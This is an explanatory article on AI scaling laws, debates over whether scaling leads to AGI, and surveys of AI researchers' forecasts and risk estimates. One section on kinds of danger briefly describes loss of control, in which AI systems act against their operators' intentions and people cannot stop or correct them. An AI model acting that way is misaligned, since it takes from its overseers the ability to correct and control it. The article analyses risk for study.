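# What AI researchers expect from scaling, and how it relates to their views on risk

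## What it means to ask how far scaling will go

In artificial intelligence, scaling means improving a system by using more computing power, more data and a larger model while keeping the basic method the same. Since about 2020 it has driven much of the progress in large language models, which are neural networks that learn by predicting text and include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers disagree about how much further scaling can go. Some expect it to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Others think today's models lack something that scaling won't supply. Whether researchers in the second group have less to fear from advanced AI depends a good deal on what they mean by scaling and which dangers they have in mind.

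### Where the idea came from

Discussions of how far scaling will go usually start with Sutton's (2019) essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin". The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode their own understanding of the game. Twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical models outperformed systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton's explanation was partly that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so researchers who design for today's machines underestimate how much of it will be available. He granted that built-in knowledge always helps at first, which is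 why researchers keep adding it.

The essay does not mention language models, and Sutton later came to see them as the wrong route. Other people connected his lesson to text prediction.

Ten months later, a group based mostly at OpenAI quantified this. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each model they measured the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a one-in-twenty chance has a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0.

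The loss fell along a power law as model size, data or computing power grew, provided the other two were not the bottleneck. For computing power *C*, spent in the best way, the fitted scaling law was:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, and a hundred times the compute multiplies it by about 0.79. A loss of 3.0 would therefore drop to 2.67 and then to 2.38. This is like narrowing the next token from 20 equally likely candidates to about 14, and then to about 11. These gains are dependable, but halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

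Kaplan and colleagues also found that the shape of the network had only a slight effect on the loss, even when they varied the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40.

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times the size of its predecessor. It could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen (2020) took this as support for a radical view, the strong version of the hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales (a design for how the network processes information), they can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on the training tasks. Branwen attributed a weak version to the laboratory DeepMind. On this version, scale matters a great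 deal, but AGI still requires researchers to find the right algorithms piece by piece, and computing power is useful partly for finding them. In a follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen recalled that the consensus at the time was that the GPT-3 paper was a disappointment.

Kaplan and colleagues pointed out an inconsistency in their own 2020 equations. Their method put most new compute into larger models and very little into more data. At around 10,000 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10^19 operations), the predicted loss fell below what so little data could support. They said this figure could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days by Branwen's figures, which is within that range.

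For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's group would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times the data, whereas Hoffmann's would multiply each by a little over three. Part of the discrepancy arose because the earlier group had used one learning-rate schedule for training runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they were. To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a DeepMind model four times its size that had been trained with the same amount of compute.

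Their fitted formula has a floor:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 1.69 represents the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, noted that other groups had reproduced the equal-growth rule, but it questioned these constants, so the exact value of 1.69 is somewhat doubtful. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that there is also no settled explanation of why the loss follows a power law. Without one, researchers can't work out from theory where the trend should end.

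### Prediction error and ability

A scaling law forecasts a model's loss, which measures how well the model predicts text. People want to know whether the model will be able to prove a theorem or run a business, and they cannot learn that from the loss.

Branwen's essay explains why, although it argues for scaling. Early in training, a model learns letter frequencies and spaces, and its error falls from 8 bits per character to about 5. Later gains are far smaller and harder to get. Any reader would notice the difference between a model that guesses "he" or "she" at random and one that always gets the pronoun right, yet their errors differ by less than 0.02 bits per character. Mistakes about cause and effect, or about whether a character is still alive, add even less to the error. If that is right, the last small reductions in error may bring the most valuable abilities, and nobody can tell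 from the size of a reduction which abilities it will bring. Branwen asked what a further 30 percent reduction would bring, answered "I don't know," and knew of nobody else who did.

Kaplan and colleagues had issued the same warning, that smooth improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

Chinchilla and Gopher make a good small test. Put their sizes and data into the 2022 formula and the losses come out at about 1.94 and 1.99, a gap of 3 percent. On a broad set of exam questions called MMLU, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent, more than seven points ahead. The gain was lopsided. In college physics Chinchilla went from Gopher's 34 percent to 46, in machine learning the two tied, and in college mathematics Chinchilla did worse, 32 against 37. The subject tests are short, so some of this is noise, but nobody could have derived the pattern from 1.94 and 1.99. (Measured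 from the floor of 1.69, the gap is nearer a fifth than 3 percent, which is one reason small changes in loss can matter more than they appear to.)

Averages can also hide jumps, because dozens of sudden jumps on single tasks average out to a gradual rise. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a conversation Patel (2026) hosted in September among three researchers about AI that improves itself, Charlie O'Neill of the company Baseten compared learning to a phase transition. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese news summary of the discussion by 张, O'Neill said a model's success rate on a single task may jump from 0.5 to 90 percent.

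The loss is still useful as a broad gauge of progress and has outlasted many benchmarks, but it is a poor predictor of which ability will come next. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic recently shared internal loss measurements for successive generations of their models, and that improvements in loss had gone together with advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

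### What counts as scaling

In 2020, "scaling" meant scaling pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text or other data. Today people also apply the word to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model tries things and receives a reward for good results, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or code that passes its tests. They also apply it to the computing power a finished model uses to write out long chains of intermediate steps before giving its answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that recent improvements came increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation during use, though larger pretraining runs still helped.

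Models with similar pretraining losses can differ in capability. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Whether o3 is a success for scaling depends on whether scaling includes new ways of training. Its makers spent more computing power on training a familiar kind of network, but they did so by rewarding correct answers. That method differs from predicting text, and the 2020 law does not cover it. Either answer is defensible, and the choice decides who gets credit for having been right. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, an early sceptic predicted that bigger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning relative to their other abilities and that little would come of it. In 2025 language models reached gold-medal scores on problems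 from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those were reasoning systems that relied on much more than size, and the sceptic had been writing about size, so the result does not clearly refute the prediction. A survey that asks whether "current approaches" will suffice leaves each respondent to decide whether such systems count.

Gains from better methods can also be hard to separate from gains from scale. Chinchilla used no more compute than Gopher, so strictly speaking its advantage came from a better training recipe. But Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Using invented numbers, he imagines a design that saves about a tenth of the effort in a small run and makes a very large run four times as efficient. Someone would have to invent such a method, but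 without the scale it would seem barely worth having.

### Three questions that people run together

"How far will scaling go?" can mean at least three things: whether scaling will keep bringing gains, whether it is enough to reach AGI, and when AGI will arrive by any route.

Whether gains continue depends first on what one counts as a gain. Bengio and colleagues cite GPT-4.5, which improved about as the scaling laws predicted but which OpenAI discontinued anyway, apparently because it wasn't worth its cost. Gains could also stop even if the scaling laws remain true, because developers run short of an input such as data. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds roughly 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and training sets are already approaching that limit. Images, video and machine-generated data may make up the shortfall. A researcher can worry about these supply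 limits without believing that language models have any inherent defect.

The claim that scaling is *enough* to reach AGI is stronger, and whether it holds depends on how AGI is defined. *How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. A definition that covers every task, including physical ones, is much harder to meet. Surveys on the subject each choose their own definition or give none.

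When AI will reach a given level of ability depends on everything else that affects progress as well as scaling, including ideas nobody has had yet. In Patel's discussion, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, thought AI might surpass the best human experts at all cognitive work done on a computer in as little as three to four years. Asked what would best explain the absence of an explosion in AI abilities by 2036, O'Neill suggested that today's combination of network design and reinforcement learning might stop yielding improvements, and that AI built on it might be unable to invent a successor. If that AI could invent one, the limits of today's approach would cause little delay.

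A researcher's belief that scaling is "not enough" is weak evidence about when they expect AGI. They could consistently think that scaling still helps, that it will not reach AGI alone, and that the missing piece will be found within a few years. This is close to Branwen's weak scaling hypothesis with an early date added. Another researcher could think that scaling is enough in principle but that AGI is distant, on the grounds that each halving of the error requires a millionfold increase in compute. Almost the only firm logical connection between these beliefs is that if scaling is enough, it must keep bringing gains until AGI arrives.

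### The limits critics name

Those who say no usually have particular shortcomings in mind, and five come up most often.

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. O'Neill describes models that lose older, general abilities after hundreds of small updates, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Long-term memory means carrying facts and experiences from one session to the next, which current systems do largely through notes and databases stored outside the network. Planning means following a sensible strategy over many steps and recovering when something unexpected happens. Criticism of AI systems' planning has weakened as they have completed longer tasks. Learning from few examples means acquiring a skill from little data, as people often do, whereas Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. A model of the physical world is a working understanding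 of how objects behave and respond to action, which critics doubt can be learned from text.

Other lists differ. For example, Feng and colleagues divide the mind of a future AGI into perception, reasoning, memory and metacognition, which is roughly the ability to monitor one's own thinking.

It is an open question whether these are limits of the architecture. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given loss, so the need for so much data may depend partly on model size. If a model keeps a file of notes to remember last week's work, observers will disagree about whether that solves the memory problem or only avoids it. In one of Bengio and colleagues' scenarios for 2030, developers struggle with continual learning and physical tasks, and progress slows. In another, they overcome such obstacles by extending existing methods or finding new ones.

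### Which danger

"Risk" needs the same treatment, because different dangers depend on different abilities.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. For this to happen, according to Bengio and colleagues, a system must have the relevant abilities, tend to use them against its operators' intentions, and work somewhere that gives it enough access and authority to do damage. In misuse, the AI does what a person wants, and that person wants to do harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or developing a biological weapon. Present harms include voice cloning for fraud, sexual images of people made without their consent, and chatbots that confidently give false information. Some of these are also misuse, so the two categories differ partly in scale and timing.

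An AI system that can't keep track of a long project is unlikely to escape human control, but it can still imitate a company director's voice well enough to get a payment approved. Weapons development falls between these cases, because a determined person can supply the planning and persistence that the model lacks and use it only for expertise. Researchers who doubt the architecture might therefore reasonably worry less about loss of control without worrying less about fraud. Several surveys ask about mass death or human extinction, which could in principle result from either misuse or loss of control, and a respondent who gives a single probability may have either in mind.

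## The AI Impacts surveys of conference authors, 2016 to 2023

Most AI researchers have never said in public how far they expect scaling to go. Since 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group in Berkeley that studies the future of AI, has surveyed thousands of them by email. She has asked when machines will outperform people, what has driven progress so far, and how good or bad the outcome might be, but she has not asked directly whether scaling will lead to AGI.

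Results are available for three rounds, from 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace ran a fourth in 2024. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, she promised the results soon, but they do not seem to have come out. In early 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues still treated the 2023 round as the latest large expert survey in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The newest available answers therefore predate o3 and other reasoning models.

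### Who took part and how the answers became one date

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) went to a random half of the people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, while another team surveyed the other half. AI Impacts invited about 4,271 people, and 738 (17 percent) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, which widened the pool to six publication venues. The team found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15 percent) replied. A small pilot had shown that a $50 reward drew more responses, so the team offered it to everyone. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk.

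No respondent saw every question. The team gave most questions to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents, which kept the survey to about 16 minutes and let the team test different wordings on comparable groups. This is also why the number of answers varies so much between results. On average, 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it.

For each question about timing, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10 percent chance in 5 years, 50 percent in 20 and 90 percent in 50. The team then fitted a smooth curve from a standard family, the gamma distributions, to the three points. Call this curve *F*ᵢ(*t*), the probability that respondent *i* gives to the milestone arriving by year *t*. The combined forecast is the plain average of all *n* curves:

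F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50 percent, which may not be the year a typical respondent would have named.

### From 2060 to 2047

The best-known result concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to ignore tasks for which being human matters in itself, such as serving on a jury, to consider what would be feasible regardless of adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

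The 50 percent date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. It then dropped to 2047 in the 2023 survey, about 14 months later. The change in the pool of authors doesn't explain the drop, because in 2023 the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave almost the same date as the other respondents. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, but the team did not ask people why they had changed their minds, and most of the 2023 respondents had not taken part in 2022.

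Forecasts for concrete tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was one year. The tasks range from folding laundry to routinely proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and the 2023 forecast for the latter was 22 years. The forecast year for a 10 percent chance of HLMI shows hardly any trend. It was 2025 in the 2016 round, 2029 in 2022 and 2027 in 2023.

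### Two questions, 69 years apart

Other respondents in 2023 answered a question about occupations instead of tasks. An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour is reached when this is true of every occupation. The combined forecast from 774 answers was a 50 percent chance of full automation by 2116, compared with 2047 for HLMI, which was based on 1,714 answers. In the 2022 survey, the 50 percent date for full automation was 2164.

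This makes little sense, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should already be able to do every job. If anything, HLMI should come later than the automation of all jobs. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) had already found a stranger version of the problem. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, but gave the same chance of automating one job, AI researcher, within 50. So the later dates for jobs aren't due only to the word "all".

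Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they mention several differences between the two sets of questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted. The occupation question came after respondents had given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's work may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. In the 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggested that people may associate jobs, more than tasks, with physical work, or may have answered about adoption despite the instruction. The latter mistake is easy to make, and Sarma and colleagues make a similar one when they describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment, although the question's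 wording rules this out.

The order of the questions may well be part of the cause, but the team never varied only the order, so the data cannot separate these explanations.

A further choice of wording also matters. Half of the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance (fixed probabilities). The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 or, depending on the question, 40 or 50 years (fixed years). In theory the two groups should have traced the same curve. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) lists the median answers before any curve-fitting:

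| Median answer, 2023 | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked to name a year gave HLMI a 50 percent chance within 20 years, while those asked for a probability at 20 years gave it 30 percent. After curve-fitting, the 50 percent date was 17 years away in the first group (fixed probabilities) and 34 in the second (fixed years). Grace and colleagues weight the two groups equally because they do not know which is more accurate. They point out that even 34 years is shorter than the combined 37 years from the 2022 survey. The shift towards earlier dates therefore holds with either question format, though the exact combined estimate of 2047 is much less certain.

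The team also estimated timelines without asking for a date. Respondents estimated what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they joined it. If each area kept up its past pace, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for full automation, though an area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

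### What respondents thought had driven progress

The series comes closest to scaling in a group of questions about the past. Respondents imagined that one input to AI research had been scarcer over the previous decade and estimated how much less progress there would have been. The 2016 team gave each person three of the five versions at random, and each version got between 59 and 71 answers. These are the medians that AI Impacts reported for 2016 and 2022:

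| Imagined change over the past decade | Progress lost, 2016 | Progress lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of computing fell 5-fold, not 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
| Half as much effort on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |

The team published the 2023 answers only as a chart. Cheaper computing again ranked as the most important input. Algorithms, which had tied for second place a year earlier, were near the bottom with researcher effort. Grace and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the answers were spread evenly enough across the inputs to count against the common idea that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress, but they left that remark out of the journal version.

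These percentages can't be read as shares of the credit, since the 2022 medians add up to 220 percent. The total can exceed 100 percent because the inputs depend on one another. A better algorithm, for example, may be worth little without the computing power to run it. The imagined losses also differ in size. Most versions of the question halve something, but the hardware version makes computing four times as expensive by the end of the period. If progress rose in direct proportion to computing power per dollar, this would reduce it by 75 percent. If progress followed the logarithm of computing power, which is closer to the pattern in the scaling laws, the loss would be ln 4 / ln 20, or about 46 percent. The median answers, 50 and 60 percent, lie between the two. So respondents thought computing mattered a great deal, but not that progress rises in direct proportion to it.

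The price of computing power is also only part of scaling. A laboratory can get more computing power by spending more, which this survey counts as funding. Grace and colleagues add that suspiciously many people answered 0 or 100 percent, which suggests that some misunderstood the question. Most importantly, the answers concern progress in the decade before each survey, so someone could credit computing power with most of that progress and still believe that language models are close to their limit.

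### How likely respondents thought a catastrophe was

Everyone got a question about the long-run effect of HLMI on humanity, supposing that it arrives at some point. They divided 100 percent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later they got one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the medians and means, and the shares in the last column come from the paper:

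| Question, 2023 | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of HLMI is extremely bad | 5% | 9% | 37.8% |
| AI causes extinction or similar | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% | 51.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. The last row breaks the rules of probability, since extinction through loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the same pattern appeared in 2022, when AI Impacts suggested it came from either chance or the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one. Now that the pattern has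 recurred, chance looks less likely.

Many respondents were both optimistic and concerned. In 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good outcome.

They also agreed more about nearer dangers. When asked about the next thirty years, 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73 percent thought the same about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. But of the respondents who were asked about other people's concerns over future AI risks, 55 percent thought those concerns were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

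### Whether early dates go with more concern

Grace and colleagues do not report how closely respondents' forecast dates for HLMI correlated with their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. The anonymised answers are public, so other researchers could calculate the correlation. The paper has only indirect evidence, which is mixed.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but concern did not rise. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent. The median stayed at 5 percent, the same as in 2016. This suggests that earlier dates don't automatically make researchers more afraid, though other things changed over the same period and the two surveys had different sets of respondents.

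Regional differences offer weak evidence of a link between expecting HLMI sooner and seeing a higher risk. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than others, and their median answer on extinction was 10 percent, against 5 percent for those from North America and Europe. But when asked about HLMI's overall effect, the Asian group gave an extremely bad outcome the same 5 percent probability as everyone else, and gave an extremely good outcome a slightly higher probability than the others did.

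Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject had a median extinction estimate of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little about it. (One table in the paper's appendix shows a much larger gap, but its figures are inconsistent with the medians in the next table.) The difference could arise because thinking about the subject makes people more worried or because worried people think about it more.

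### The dispute over the method

Critics first notice that 85 percent of the people invited did not answer. Perhaps those who did were the ones who fear AI. In her *FAQ* Grace replies that a 15 percent response rate is normal or better for a list this long, and that a similar survey in 2025 got 4 percent. Few people can have quit when they saw the questions about extinction, because 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Her best argument is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent. These people are unlikely to have taken part because they feared extinction.

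That is a good defence of the median, but a weaker one of the means and of the share of people who gave 10 percent or more, because a modest surplus of worried respondents could raise both. It is also awkward, because it implies that 5 percent is the answer of people who, by their own account, have hardly considered the matter.

The team compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents. People in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to reply as the average invitee, though seniority made little difference to answers about extremely bad outcomes. People in Asia also replied less often, and since they tend to expect HLMI sooner, a more representative sample might have produced an earlier date. For the 2024 round, Grace added a link where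 people could explain why they were declining. Twelve did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research.

Another objection is that people are bad at small probabilities and may write "5 percent" when they mean something tiny. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, members of the public gave extinction estimates almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as the odds of death by lightning. Grace answers that someone who means one in a million would more naturally write 0 or 1 than 5, and that nobody, to her knowledge, has replicated the result. Wording also matters here. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked conference authors a reworded version of the question in 2019 and got a median of 2 percent for an extremely bad outcome (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022).

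Grace concedes that "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers futures in which everyone is alive but has lost all power, and that some of the written comments suggest respondents had these in mind. Calling the 5 percent a "risk of extinction" is therefore misleading. She also grants that answers this scattered and sensitive to wording cannot be reliable forecasts, but thinks they are still useful as evidence against the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

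In a reanalysis that AI Impacts published on its own site, Adamczewski examined the curves fitted to respondents' answers. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it cannot in general pass through three points. One respondent gave a milestone a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98 percent. Better curves still hardly changed the combined forecast, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

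The averaging matters far more. An average of probabilities barely changes if an answer is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, and a minority who think that something will never happen can hold the average down for centuries. The averaged curve for full automation does not reach 80 percent until 2843. Adamczewski instead used the median respondent at each date, although he has very low confidence that this is an improvement. He also treated tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and gave them equal weight. His combined forecast is a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. The experts disagreed widely about 2048, with a quarter giving less than 1 percent and another quarter more than 60 percent.

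AI Impacts recommended Adamczewski's report in a short December 2024 post, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and plans to use his code for future rounds. Readers of the research literature will mostly have seen the earlier date, which is the forecast for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the preprint. Seven gave a forecast for tasks or occupations, of which six reported only the one for tasks and one reported both.

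## The 2022 survey of language-processing researchers

Grace's team asked researchers what had driven past progress, while Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked how far scaling could go. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, they put 32 statements to researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. They called the project the NLP Community Metasurvey because respondents gave their own opinions and also predicted everyone else's.

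### Who answered, and how

In all, 480 people completed the survey, but the published results cover only the 327 who had co-written at least two papers in the previous three years for conferences and journals of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional society. By the team's count, 6,323 people met that condition, so the results include about 5 percent of them. The Decoder's *Where AI researchers agree*, a news report on the survey, gives the percentages alongside the figure of 480, which makes the sample look bigger than it was.

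The sample was not random. The team advertised the survey on Twitter, on mailing lists and at a conference, and promised to give $10 to charity for each response. Twitter brought in 37 percent of respondents. People in the United States made up 58 percent of the sample but 35 percent of ACL members, while people in the Asia-Pacific region made up 8 percent of the sample and 26 percent of members. Almost three quarters of respondents worked in universities.

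For each statement, respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. There was no neutral answer, and respondents were asked to choose a "weakly" option if they leaned even slightly one way. They could also opt out, for instance by calling the question ill-posed. The published percentages combine weak and full agreement and exclude those who opted out, who were fewer than a fifth of respondents for every statement.

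Respondents then estimated what share of the target group would agree, choosing from five ranges such as 20–40 percent. The team averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges. It borrowed the idea of asking for these estimates from the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who had surveyed their own profession and suspected that a field's received wisdom often reflects what most people believe the majority thinks. Misjudging colleagues' views can lead a junior researcher to drop a good topic because she expects reviewers to dislike it, or to write pages defending a view that nearly all her readers already hold.

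### 17 percent, against a predicted 47

The statement on scaling was that if researchers had whatever computing power and data "could come to exist this century", "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP".

The statement allows for all the resources that might be available by 2100, but it strictly limits the methods, and the word "any" makes it very broad. Only 17 percent agreed, even though respondents who leaned only slightly toward agreement were counted.

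The statement doesn't mention AGI, but anyone who expected scaling alone to produce AGI should probably have agreed with it, because AGI could presumably also handle the important language tasks. So probably no more than 17 percent expected AGI from scaling alone, although respondents may have differed over what counts as an existing technique.

On average, respondents had predicted that 47 percent would agree. This was the survey's largest gap between prediction and result. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of large models, such as Google's PaLM, did not reflect what most of the field thought. Enthusiasts may have been more vocal, particularly on social media, where many respondents followed the field.

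The team also suggests that people who don't know the answer guess something near the middle, which must account for part of the gap. Average predictions for the 32 statements stayed between 35 and 73 percent, while actual agreement ranged from 17 to 89 percent. But guessing near the middle should only shrink the differences between statements, and respondents also got the order wrong. They expected the scaling statement to be more popular than one saying that explicit representations of linguistic structure will be necessary (47 percent against 38), when it was far less popular (17 against 50).

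In the conference version of the paper, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) add that respondents may have pictured a sample with more people from industry, where work is more closely associated with scaling. That could have contributed, but only an extreme misjudgement of the sample would explain the whole overestimate. Respondents would have had to imagine that more than a third of the sample worked in industry and that all of them agreed, with everyone else agreeing at the true rate of 17 percent. The actual proportion from industry was 22 percent.

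Some research on the wisdom of crowds recommends choosing whichever answer turns out to be more popular than people predicted, which here would be disagreement, the sceptics' answer. This rule beats a majority vote on factual questions that only a well-informed minority can answer. Its record on predictions about the future is more mixed, and Michael and colleagues do not claim that it settles whether the sceptics were right. They also warn that some respondents may have answered partly to take sides, since many would have recognised the statement as the slogan of a known camp.

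### What else respondents believed

Few respondents thought scaling was enough, but more than half thought that it was leading somewhere. These are the answers closest to the subject, with the average predictions:

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling existing techniques can solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
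| Explicit linguistic structure will be necessary for some important problems | 50% | 38% |
| Strong assumptions designed by experts will be necessary for some important problems | 51% | 37% |
| One of the five most-cited systems in 2030 will probably draw clearly on linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | 42% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority | 58% | 56% |
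| AI could plausibly transform society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |

At least about 40 percent of respondents must have thought both that recent large models were significant steps toward AGI and that scaling existing techniques would not solve every important problem in their field. (The figure is 57 minus 17, and is approximate because slightly different people opted out of each statement.) This combination of views is roughly Branwen's weak scaling hypothesis, and it would not have shown up in a survey that only included a question about whether scaling was sufficient.

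Responses to another question show the same pattern. When asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, 27 percent of respondents chose more hardware and data. Scaling therefore ranked second to better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks, which 33 percent chose. Respondents had expected scaling to be the most common answer.

The 72 percent who saw too much focus on scale may have been more concerned about who controls research and its environmental impact than about whether scaling works. Someone could think that scaling works very well and still resent that only a few companies can afford it. The answer correlated with the view that private firms have too much influence over the field (0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1), which was the strongest link between statements in different parts of the survey. It also correlated with concern about the carbon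 footprint of training large models (0.38).

The expectation that cognitive science or linguistics would shape a leading system surprised the team. The statement required "specific, non-trivial results" from the last 50 years. The team thought that even the most-cited systems of 2022 fell short of this standard, because they drew on little more from cognitive science than loose notions of neurons and attention, which are more than 50 years old.

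### AGI, catastrophe and scaling

Michael and colleagues published one cross-tabulation on AGI. Among people who thought AGI should be a significant priority, 74 percent saw recent work as progress toward it, compared with 37 percent of people who did not think it should be a priority. These figures imply that about 73 percent of those who saw progress thought AGI should be a priority, compared with about 36 percent of those who did not see progress.

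People who doubted that the field was approaching AGI were thus about half as likely to want it studied, though more than a third of them still did. The statement covered AGI's benefits as well as its risks, so agreement with it measures interest more than fear. The data can't show which belief came first, and someone who already cares about AGI may be quicker to see signs of it.

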